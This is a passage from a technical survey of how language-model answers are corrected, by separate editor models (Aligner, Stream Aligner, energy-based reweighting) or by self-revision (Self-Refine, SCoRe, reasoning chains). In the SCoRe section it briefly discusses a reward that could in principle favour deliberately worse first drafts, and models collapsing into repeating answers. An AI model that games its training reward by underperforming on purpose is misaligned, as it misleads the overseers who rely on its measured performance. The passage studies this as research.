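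The settings may have contributed. In at least some of their experiments, Ji and colleagues ran the editor with a frequency penalty of 1.2, which makes a token less likely the more often it has already appeared in the output. Long texts repeat words like "the" and "you" many times, so the penalty makes faithful copying harder as the output gets longer. Ji and colleagues don't say whether they used the penalty for the shelf answer.

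Aligner also does not compute a difference between the draft and the corrected answer. Two texts of different lengths cannot be subtracted like lists of numbers, so the training target is the complete corrected answer. If 90 of that answer's 100 tokens repeat the draft, 90 of the 100 terms in the loss measure how well the model copies. Tandon and colleagues' corrector was closer to ResNet in this respect, because it produced only the edit.

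*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), a later paper on ResNet, replaced the plain addition with versions that have their own parameters, such as gates that control how much of *x* gets through. These versions can represent exact copying and more, but their training error was higher, so the difficulty lay in finding the right weights rather than in what the network could express. Similarly, a 7B language model used as an editor can copy a paragraph, but training won't necessarily make it do so reliably.

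Ji and colleagues also write that ResNet uses a similar approach to mitigate vanishing gradients, a problem in which the training signal shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through many layers. But in the original ResNet paper, Kaiming He and colleagues checked the gradients in their ordinary networks, found that they had not vanished, and argued that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be why deeper networks were harder to train. In any case, no gradient passes from Aligner's editor to the upstream model, which stays fixed during training, whereas ResNet's blocks adapt to one another.

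### What the training objective guarantees

Aligner's training does have a mathematical justification, which doesn't depend on the comparison with ResNet. As before, π is the upstream model's probability of writing a draft *y*, and μ is the editor's probability of turning it into the correction *y*꜀. The two models together can arrive at *y*꜀ from any draft, so its total probability is a sum over all of them:

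π′(*y*꜀ | *x*) = Σ_*y* μ(*y*꜀ | *y*, *x*) π(*y* | *x*).

None of the terms is negative. The sum is therefore at least as large as the single term for *y*ₒ, the draft in the training data:

π′(*y*꜀ | *x*) ≥ μ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*) π(*y*ₒ | *x*).

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log π′(*y*꜀ | *x*) ≤ −log μ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*) − log π(*y*ₒ | *x*).

The left side is the loss that supervised fine-tuning would try to reduce if the two models were one. Only μ on the right side depends on the editor, so when Ji and colleagues train the editor to reproduce corrections, they lower an upper bound on the combined system's loss.

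Suppose the upstream model writes draft A with probability 0.7 and draft B with probability 0.3, and the editor turns A into the good answer with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6. The combined system gives the good answer with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. If the training data contains only draft A, the bound is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

The bound can improve while the system gets worse. If further training on A raises the editor's 0.9 to 1.0 but lowers its 0.6 on B to 0.2, the bound rises from 0.63 to 0.70, while the true probability falls from 0.81 to 0.76.

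The bound is also extremely loose for real answers. A draft of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, so the bound on the combined probability can't exceed that figure even if the editor is perfect. The bound is even looser when the upstream model did not write the training drafts. Claude 2, for example, would very rarely produce an Alpaca-7B draft word for word. This doesn't interfere with training, because the term for π is constant, but it means the bound guarantees little about the combined probability.

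The inequality also doesn't show that correction improves an answer. The derivation does not depend on *y*꜀ being better than *y*ₒ, so the inequality would hold even if the annotators had made every draft worse. Any improvement an editor makes comes from the corrections in its training data and from how well it generalizes to new drafts.

### Learning to copy, and how much to correct

Ji and colleagues use a warm-up phase, in which the editor learns to copy drafts, in place of ResNet's built-in addition. They tried warm-up sets of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data and tested the resulting editors on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. They report that warm-up improved the final results and worked best "when the proportion is 10k to 50k".

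That range doesn't match the experiment. The training set has 50,000 examples, so the four proportions come to 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000, and the largest is only half the range's upper end. The intended range may have been 10% to 50%, or 5,000 to 25,000 examples. The paper adds that the right amount is hard to find and would take more training resources. So there is some evidence that practice in copying helps, as the ResNet comparison would predict, but little guidance on how much an editor needs.

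A trained editor changes some drafts slightly and others completely, and Ji and colleagues looked for a quantity inside the 7B editor that controls how much it changes a draft. Like other modern language models, the editor has ResNet-style residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running total called the residual stream. These connections act on the editor's internal numbers, not on the draft.

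For a set of questions and drafts, Ji and colleagues recorded the editor's internal activations twice, once with the opening of the draft as the output so far and once with the opening of the correction. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and extracted the main direction of the differences. Projecting the editor's activations onto this direction gives a correction score for each output token at each layer.

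They plotted the score over the first 20 output tokens for two examples, one that the editor corrected and one that it tended to copy. The plots differed mainly in the early layers. They concluded that the early layers set the degree of correction according to the draft's quality, and that the middle and late layers carry it out. Two examples are weak evidence, and the plots can't show that the draft's quality, rather than its length or subject, caused the difference.

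The steering experiment is more convincing, because it intervenes on the model. Ji and colleagues added the same direction to the editor's residual stream, multiplied by a coefficient α, and measured how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each draft into its edit, divided by the draft's length. This measure rose almost linearly with α (*R*² was about 0.93), as the edits went from near-verbatim copies to much heavier corrections than usual.

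An adjustable editor would be useful for strong upstream models, where a low damage rate matters most. But the experiment measured how much the text changed at each setting, not how many drafts the editor repaired or damaged.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

An editor of complete drafts may have to repair the consequences of an early mistake all the way down the page. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, shortened the unit of correction to one sentence. Most of the team had also worked on Aligner. Their procedure is a loop:

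1. The upstream model receives the question and the answer so far, and writes the next sentence.
2. The editor receives the same material and the new sentence, and rewrites or copies that sentence.
3. The program adds the edited sentence to the answer so far.
4. The loop repeats until the editor returns an empty sentence or the answer reaches its maximum length.

The upstream model thus continues from corrected text. In one example, the task is to compute *a*³ + *a*⁴*b*² + *a*²*b*⁴ + *b*³, where *a* and *b* are the roots of *x*² − 4*x* + 5 = 0. The upstream model writes that it will use Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of an equation to its coefficients, but then gives the formulas incorrectly. Without correction, its final answer is 10. The editor keeps the statement that Vieta's formulas will be used and rewrites the faulty sentence to give the correct sum and product of the roots.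 The upstream model then expands the expression correctly and gets the right answer, 154.

Correcting each sentence before the upstream model writes the next is closer to ResNet in one respect. Each block in a ResNet's long stack makes a modest change that later blocks build on, and the loop does something similar with sentences. However, the corrector still has to learn to copy. A bad edit directly spoils only one sentence, but the upstream model will build on that sentence too. The upstream model must also be able to continue a partly written answer, which not every company's interface allows.

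For training, Lou and colleagues had five upstream models write sentences in answer to prompts from HH-RLHF and MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat then revised the sentences, with instructions to rewrite bad ones, improve neutral ones and keep good ones. The loss is the same as Aligner's, except that the editor also takes the answer so far as input. Lou and colleagues trained a 2B editor on Gemma and an 8B editor on Llama3.

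On math problems, the 8B editor raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 percentage points. An editor as large as the upstream model raised it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds and by up to 4.1 after five more, so the extra size helped very little. With the weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct, which solved 13.75% of the problems unaided, the 8B editor added 11.3 points and the 2B editor 6.1. Supervised fine-tuning of the same upstream model lowered its accuracy by half a point, and DPO raised it by 0.3. Lou and colleagues also trained ordinary Aligner editors for the math task and found that a 2B editor working sentence by sentence matched a 70B editor working on whole drafts. They attribute this to the upstream model, which does most of the reasoning once its errors are corrected.

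The results for open-ended questions are harder to interpret. For Llama2-70B-Chat with the 2B editor, Lou and colleagues report a 36.0% improvement in harmlessness, but they give the improvement in helpfulness as 41.2% in one place and 76.1% in another. Performance generally rises with the number of rounds, which they present as a benefit of more correction. But an answer is only two sentences long after two rounds, so part of the rise must come from answers being finished. After many rounds, helpfulness declines again as the answers become wordy.

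In another tested variant, the editor completes the answer by itself after the last round of correction. With a single round, in which the upstream model contributes one sentence, this variant reached 80% of its highest helpfulness score. Much of the improvement in helpfulness therefore seems to come from the editor's own writing rather than from knowledge it draws out of the larger model. The evidence that the upstream model contributes is stronger in math, where performance kept rising with more rounds and a 2B model could hardly have solved the problems alone.

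Lou and colleagues repeated the activation study on their math editor. Steering again had a nearly linear effect on the amount of change. They also found that the scores for corrected and copied sentences differed across more layers than in Aligner, and suggest this is because finding the error is the hard part of correcting mathematics.

### Adding log-probabilities instead of editing text

There is an older use of "residual" in text generation that comes much closer to ResNet's sum. It applies to the probabilities of whole texts, and these are numbers that one can add and subtract. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, kept a finished language model π fixed and trained a second network to assign each text *y* a single number, the energy *E*(*y*). The combined model is

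*p*(*y*) = π(*y*) exp(−*E*(*y*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. In logarithms this becomes

log *p*(*y*) = log π(*y*) − *E*(*y*) − log *Z*.

The original model's log-probability corresponds to *x*, and −*E*(*y*) corresponds to *F*(*x*). If the energy is zero everywhere, the combined model is exactly the original one, so preserving the original requires no learning.

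Training the energy network is a classification task. The network learns to give negative energy to texts by people and positive energy to texts by π. Deng and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best energy is log π(*y*) minus the log-probability of *y* in human writing. This is literally a residual, the difference between what the model produces and what it should produce. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) connects the name with the source of the negative examples. Because they come from the original model, the energy network only has to learn what that model gets wrong.

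Computing *Z* directly is infeasible because Deng and colleagues' vocabulary allows 50,096⁴⁰ possible continuations of 40 tokens. To generate text, they draw several complete continuations from π, calculate the energy of each, and pick one at random with probability proportional to exp(−*E*). The combined model predicted text from books and news articles better than ordinary language models did, and human judges preferred its output. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (2024) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which generate text by gradually removing noise. Its classifier separates real text from the output of the noise-removing network.

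*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the formula so that it works one token at a time. In its Residual Alignment Model, a small language model *q* replaces the energy term:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = π(*y* | *x*) *q*(*y* | *x*) / *Z*(*x*).

Like any language model, the small model takes the question and the answer so far as input, not a draft, and its probabilities reweight those of the upstream model. Suppose there are three candidates for the next token. The upstream model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the small model gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The products are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01, which add up to 0.34. Dividing by 0.34 gives about 0.35, 0.62 and 0.03. The second token is now the most likely because the small model gives it a much higher probability than the first. The third token, which has a low probability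 under both models, has become even less likely.

#### How the small model learns

Training starts from the ordinary fine-tuning loss for the combined model:

−log *p*(*y* | *x*) = −log π(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*) + log *Z*(*x*).

The term for π is constant, because the upstream model doesn't change. *Z*(*x*) is the average of *q*(*y* | *x*) over answers that the upstream model might write, and there are far too many of those to add up. *Leveraging Importance Sampling* therefore replaces the logarithm of this average with the average of the logarithm, which is never larger. After adding a weight α between 0 and 1, the loss is

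(average of −log *q* over target answers) + α × (average of log *q* over upstream answers).

Training makes the target answers more probable under *q* and the upstream model's answers less probable. Developers can generate the upstream answers once, in advance. If they have preference pairs, they don't need an upstream model, because they can use the better answer as the target and the worse one in place of the upstream answer.

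The substitution turns the loss into a lower bound, which gives a weaker guarantee than Aligner's upper bound. Lowering an upper bound reduces the highest value the true loss can take, but when a lower bound falls, the true loss can stay the same or rise. It rises in the three-token example if the second token is the target, α = 1, and the small model's probabilities change to 0.25, just under 0.75, and almost zero. The bound falls without limit as the last probability approaches zero, yet the combined probability of the target drops from 0.62 to 0.60.

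A small α limits this. The experiments used values from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the results differed little. At the low end, the loss is nearly the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning of a small model, so most of the method's effect there must come from multiplying the two models' probabilities rather than from the special loss.

#### How the two models generate an answer

For each new token, the procedure has three steps:

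1. The upstream model proposes several candidates, drawn from its more probable tokens.
2. The small model weights each candidate by the probability it gives that token.
3. The program rescales the weights to add up to 1 and draws one candidate accordingly.

Both models then continue from the chosen token. Users see the first word almost at once, whereas Aligner has to wait for a complete draft. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) is above 0.1, the program samples from the upstream model alone. This safeguard is a kind of built-in shortcut, since it removes the influence of a small model that has gone badly wrong, but it also switches off large corrections. The divergence in the three-token example is about 0.41, so under this rule the program would have ignored the small model there.

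Choosing token by token does not give quite the distribution that the formula defines. An appendix of *Leveraging Importance Sampling* offers a proof that the two agree, but the proof exchanges a sum and a product, which is valid only if the probabilities of later tokens don't depend on earlier ones. In a language model, they do. For example, in a two-token answer, both models might give *a* and *b* a probability of 0.5 each as the first token. After *a*, both models give the same token a probability of 0.9 and the alternative 0.1. After *b*, one model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The formula gives more weight to first tokens after which the models agree, so the probability of *a* is 0.82. The token-by-token procedure doesn't take later tokens into account, so it gives *a* only 0.5. Deng and colleagues had already derived the exact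 rule for a single token, which requires an average over all possible continuations, but they found that it took too much computation for practical use. The shortcut may still produce good answers, and a later section covers how the method compares with Aligner in tests.

Multiplying probabilities requires the two models to share a token vocabulary. If the upstream model is from the Llama 3 family, the small model has to be too, and even a Llama 2 model won't work. Companies with closed models rarely publish the probabilities or a matching small model. An editor like Aligner avoids these restrictions because it exchanges only text with the upstream model. For the same reason, it can't add a correction to the draft and has to write the whole answer again.

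## The second view: a model can learn to revise its own answers

A small editor can't restore a fact that is missing from both the draft and its own parameters, and Ngweta and colleagues' editors did worst on factual accuracy. The upstream model is usually larger and has more knowledge, so according to the second view, it should revise its own drafts if developers have trained it to do so.

### Why one model might be enough

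Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, observe that models often have the knowledge to answer correctly but fail to use it. A strong model can often fill in one part of a mathematical proof when given the rest, even if it can't write the whole proof from scratch. A draft can help in a similar way by giving the second attempt partial results to start from.

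A practical argument for self-correction is that developers run one model instead of building and running a system of several, although the large model then has to generate each answer twice. If the ability to revise grows with general ability, self-correction should also improve with each new upstream model without further work, whereas a finished corrector stays the same.

A model that makes a mistake while writing may miss it again while rereading. The main forms of self-correction address this problem in different ways.

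### Prompted critique and revision

The earliest methods used prompts alone. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used self-correction to produce training data at Anthropic:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request that crowdworkers wrote to provoke a harmful response. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the draft recommends an app for it.
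2. A second prompt asks the same model to identify what is harmful in its answer. It replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. A third prompt asks for a version without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the idea.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, each time with a principle drawn at random from a short written list, the "constitution".
5. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on the final revisions.

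In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, a model judges which of two answers better fits the principles. The finished assistant doesn't revise its answers when it talks to users. Bai and colleagues found that repeated revision made answers progressively less harmful, and that writing a critique first worked better than asking for the new version immediately. But the task favored self-correction. The prompts were designed to produce bad drafts, and the critique request named the kinds of fault to look for, so the model rarely had to decide whether a draft needed changing.

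*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) runs a similar loop at the time of use. The model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and then rewrites it with all the earlier attempts and feedback in view. The feedback should name a specific passage and a concrete change. The loop runs for at most four rounds. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time. The feedback recommends the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, and the next version uses it.

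The table gives scores before and after refinement on four of the seven tasks. In constrained generation, the model has to write a sentence that includes 20 to 30 given concepts.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Constrained generation | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
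| School arithmetic | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

Each pair of dialogue scores gives the percentages of comparisons that the draft and the refined answer won, so the difference is a net win rate, which is 49.2% for GPT-4. Part of the improvement may come from poor first drafts. Kumar and colleagues object that weak prompts for the first answers left more room for revision to help, and GPT-4's drafts did score strangely low on constrained generation, at a third of what ChatGPT's did. Human judges preferred ChatGPT's refined answer to all four drafts it wrote separately, so the gains aren't just the result of generating more text.

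The models hardly improved at arithmetic because they didn't find their errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, the gain rose above five points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed refinements of code and arithmetic. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33%. Only 6% failed because the model carried out good feedback badly.

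These results give some support to the claim that stronger models revise better. GPT-4 gained more than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks except arithmetic, where neither gained much. Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, couldn't refine its answers even when the researchers gave it correct feedback. It either repeated the draft or invented a conversation. But ChatGPT gained less than GPT-3.5 on dialogue and code, so stronger models don't always gain more.

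### Training a model to revise: SCoRe

If prompts aren't enough, developers can train the model on examples of good revisions. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this before building their own method, SCoRe, and found that the model tends to learn to leave its first answer unchanged.

They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from MATH and then prompted it to correct any error, without saying whether there was one. One training method, STaR, fine-tuned the model on its own successful revisions. Another, Pair-SFT, used wrong answers paired with right ones to the same problem, much as Welleck and colleagues had done for a separate corrector. They also tried both methods with added examples in which a right answer stays right. The table covers 500 test problems. All values are percentages, and the two rates are calculated from the published shares.

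| Training | Draft accuracy | After revision | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

Pair-SFT reduced the damage to correct answers but barely raised the repair rate. With right-to-right examples added, the model neither damaged correct answers nor repaired wrong ones. Welleck and colleagues trained their arithmetic corrector without such examples, and it broke many correct programs. A developer can therefore include too many right-to-right examples or too few.

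#### Why fine-tuning fails

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first, which they call behavior collapse, is that a model can fit the training data fairly well by writing a good first answer and then repeating it with small changes or none. The fine-tuned models did often make no edits.

The second is a mismatch between training and use. Fine-tuning changes the model, so its new drafts contain different mistakes from those in the training data. During training, the model got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of drafts from its original version but worse at correcting its new ones. A separate editor is less exposed to this problem because training it doesn't change the model that writes the drafts. Results on code fit that explanation. Pair-SFT raised a Gemini model's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%, but when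 the same model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, since the model practises on drafts it has just written, but it doesn't prevent collapse. If the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, a model gets the same reward for answering correctly at once and repeating itself as for correcting a wrong draft. When Kumar and colleagues tried plain reinforcement learning, the first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them didn't grow.

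#### The two stages

SCoRe makes it less rewarding for a model to repeat its first answer. In the first stage of training, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. Since the first answers can't improve much, the model has to raise its reward by revising them.

In the second stage, both answers count. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 if the first and second answer are right and 0 if they are wrong. The reward, leaving aside penalties for drifting from the original model, is

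*r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where α is a positive constant, ideally greater than 1. With α = 2, a repaired draft earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 and a spoiled one 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. Two right answers earn 2 and two wrong ones earn 0. Without the last term, repairing a draft and spoiling one would both earn 1.

This reward is higher for a wrong draft followed by a repair than for two right answers, so training could in principle favor bad drafts. There is little sign that it did. Draft accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on MATH and fell by only 1.3 points on the HumanEval programming problems.

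In one of the successful repairs, *n* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model has to find the remainder of (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6). The draft correctly reduces this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but then gives the remainder of 192 as 1. The revision replaces the 8 with its remainder, 1, to get 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, which gives the right answer, 3. The model corrected its error by doing an easier calculation, without needing any new knowledge.

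#### How much came from revision

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Revising raised the SCoRe-trained model's accuracy by 4.4 points and lowered the original model's by 11.2, and the reported figure is the gap between those two changes. But someone using the original model could have kept its drafts, which were 52.6% accurate. SCoRe's final answers are 11.8 points more accurate than those drafts, and 7.4 of those points come from SCoRe writing better drafts.

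The same kind of reinforcement learning, aimed only at the first answer, produced a model that got 61.8% right in a single attempt. Training for revision therefore added just 2.6 points, or 13 problems out of 500, and required a second answer to every problem. The evidence for revision is stronger on HumanEval, where a SCoRe version of Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 52.4% to 64.6% by revising. Revision also helped more than independent attempts when both produced 32 solutions to each MATH problem and took a majority vote. The 16 drafts and their 16 revisions gained 10.5 points over a single attempt, while 32 independent attempts gained 7.4.

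SCoRe's accuracy after revision dropped from 64.4% to 61.4% without the first stage and to 62.6% without the bonus for progress. Its training requires an automatic way to check whether answers are correct, so it can't be applied directly to advice for an angry parent. Developers also need access to the model's parameters.

### Correction within one chain of thought

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, write out a long chain of thought before they give an answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and the models develop habits of checking and backtracking in the process. A model may write "Wait" halfway through a calculation, then go back and redo it. Because there is no separate draft or second prompt, researchers have to decide what to treat as the draft before they can count repairs and damage.

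*First Try Matters* (2025) treats the first candidate answer in the chain as the draft and everything after it as reflection. Across eight models, more than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. By this measure, much of the checking is wasted, but the measure doesn't count mistakes the model fixes before its first candidate answer.

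Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested whether models correct mistakes planted in their solutions. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and Llama 3.1 405B inserted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing a multiplication with a division. The original model then continued from the altered text as if it were its own, and Llama 3.1 405B graded the result. In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. The planted error changed 1.2 to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated an overtime rate of $15 an hour, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

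The table shows the percentage of problems solved without interference and with an error planted in the model's own reasoning. QwQ and R1 are the two reasoning models.

| Model | GSM8K | With error | MATH-500 | With error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
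| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

R1 recovered from nearly all the planted errors, while the three smallest models recovered from few. R1 is by far the largest model, so its result alone doesn't show whether size or training made the difference. QwQ is better evidence that training matters, because it did better than two models more than twice its size. The ordinary 70B models still recovered from about half the errors. Silver and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning amplifies an ability that models already have.

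These figures may overstate how well models handle their own mistakes. A planted error is unlike anything the model would have written and often contradicts a number in the question, which may make it easier to spot. A wrong idea about how to solve the problem would be harder to detect. Even so, the results help explain the low yield in *First Try Matters*. If a reasoning model repairs most slips as it works, few are left by the time it has a candidate answer.

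### What an added revision does for recent models

Asking a model to revise a finished answer can help or hurt, depending on the method. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, CorrectBench, to compare 11 correction methods on seven sets of about 100 questions each. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised scores by 6.7 points on MATH and 5.3 on GSM8K. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), which has the model write and answer questions that test its draft, raised them by 4.2 and 5.8. Reflexion without external tools lowered them by 10.1 and 18.8.

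The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Self-Refine raised the average from 18.6% to 40.7%. This gain calls for caution because, like the arithmetic result described earlier, it started from an oddly low score. GPQA normally offers four choices, so guessing would score 25%, yet several models scored below 10% at first. Something other than a lack of scientific knowledge must have lowered their scores, and the revision may only have corrected that.

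Tie and colleagues also measured CoVe's repair and damage rates with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column applies the formula for a single revision to that model's own starting accuracy.

| Questions | Starting accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA (facts from several texts) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

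Tie and colleagues describe these as high repair rates with little damage, which is fair. But the benefit almost vanishes where Claude was already right more than 80% of the time.

CorrectBench concludes that reasoning models gain little from added self-correction. Its explanation, that these models have already checked their work, is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The conclusion rests largely on DeepSeek-V3, which the paper counts as a reasoning model because its developers trained it partly on R1's output. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model in the usual sense, gained considerably on most test sets. However, its starting scores were suspiciously low. It scored 63.4% on GSM8K, where Silver and colleagues had measured 95.2% for an earlier version. CorrectBench also can't establish whether training for self-correction helps, because it compares fine-tuned models as different as Llama2-7B and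 Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single baseline, so a gain may only reflect a better starting model.

#### The kind of task

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, from June 2026, tested newer models on tasks chosen according to how easily a model can check its own answer. SAT is at the easy end. The task is to find a set of true-or-false values that makes a logical formula true, which is hard, but checking the values only requires going through the formula. BBEH contains difficult reasoning problems. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions, and the study used the multiple-choice ones.

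The rates below are calculated from the published shares for two of the five models. "Gemini" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except on HLE, where it is Gemini 2.5 Pro. All values are percentages.

| Task and model | Before | After | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 74 | 0 |
| SAT, Gemini | 97.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| BBEH open questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8 | 31.9 | 14 | 24 |
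| BBEH open questions, Gemini | 80.9 | 82.3 | 9 | 0.5 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 20 | 38 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini | 84.0 | 85.1 | 25 | 3 |
| HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 12 | 77 |
| HLE, Gemini | 34.2 | 35.4 | 16 | 27 |

On SAT, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average across the five models and introduced almost no new ones. On HLE, Haiku abandoned 77% of its right answers but still gained 2.5 points, because it had few right answers to lose. Most of those were probably lucky guesses, so revision replaced one guess with another. Haiku did worse at the word game Codenames, where it has to choose a clue for another player. It changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, so it was hardly judging the clue.

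Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in the study, gained one to three points on SAT and on both sets of BBEH questions. It corrected only 9% of its wrong answers to BBEH's open questions, but it kept nearly all the right ones. This suggests that a strong model can keep its damage rate low without being trained specifically to revise, at least on some tasks.

Revision tended to help more on the BBEH subtasks whose answers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated as easier for a model to verify (Spearman's ρ = 0.65). This correlation depends on the two models' judgment of what is easy to verify. The study also didn't compare revision with a second independent attempt, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation.

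A model that revises its own work also needs everything it had when it wrote the draft. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) had a model revise its own transcripts of speech. Without the recording, the model introduced errors into 12.8% to 31.9% of the correct transcripts, in one case changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the recording, it did so for 1.0% to 2.6%.

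### Repeated revision

If one revision helps, another might help more. The accounting for a single revision extends easily to several. Let *p*ₜ be the accuracy after *t* revisions, with repair rate *f* and damage rate *b* the same each time. The right answers after the next revision are the ones that survived and the ones it repaired:

*p*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *b*)*p*ₜ + *f*(1 − *p*ₜ).

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, that is, when (1 − *p*)*f* = *pb*. Solving for *p* gives the limit

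*p*\* = *f*/(*f* + *b*),

and each revision multiplies the distance to this limit by 1 − *f* − *b*. With *f* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the limit is 0.75 and the distance shrinks to 60% each time. A model that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.66 and then to about 0.70. One that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.84 and then to about 0.80. The starting accuracy affects how long the process takes, but not where it ends.

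*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, from August 2025, derives the same limit in different notation. It estimates both rates from one revision and uses them to predict accuracy over five. The predicted and measured curves were close for the combinations of eight models and eight datasets that the researchers tested. When they gave Llama3-8B sets of starting answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right, accuracy moved towards the same value each time. With the prompt "Are you sure?", which makes models give up right answers, the limit on GSM8K was below the starting accuracy, and each revision lowered accuracy.

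The same calculation can be applied to the GSM8K rates given earlier. Llama3-8B started at 71.0% and has a limit of about 84%. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6% and has a limit of about 88%, so it would have lost more right answers with more rounds. Qwen2.5-72B started at 95.7% and could rise to about 99%, because it rarely changed right answers to wrong ones.

The theory assumes that the rates stay constant, but they should fall if some errors are easier to repair than others. If half of the wrong drafts have a 60% chance of repair and the rest have none, the first revision repairs 30% of the wrong drafts. Most of the remaining errors can't be repaired, so the second revision repairs only 17% of them. Llama3-8B's measured rates stayed nearly constant, so the problem may be small in practice, but five rounds on fairly easy tests don't rule it out. The theory also assumes that each revision uses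 only the latest answer, so it doesn't strictly cover Self-Refine, which keeps the whole history. Self-Refine's gains still shrink in a similar way. In constrained generation, successive rounds added 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points.

Training can raise the limit, because it can change the two rates the limit depends on. On the rates measured for MATH, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a limit of 24% before training with SCoRe and 86% after it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* therefore goes too far in claiming that the limit "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", on the grounds that it can't be exceeded and is often not very high. A second revision would raise the trained model's accuracy from 64.4% to about 68% if the rates held, but Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one revision and warn that later ones may be less effective.

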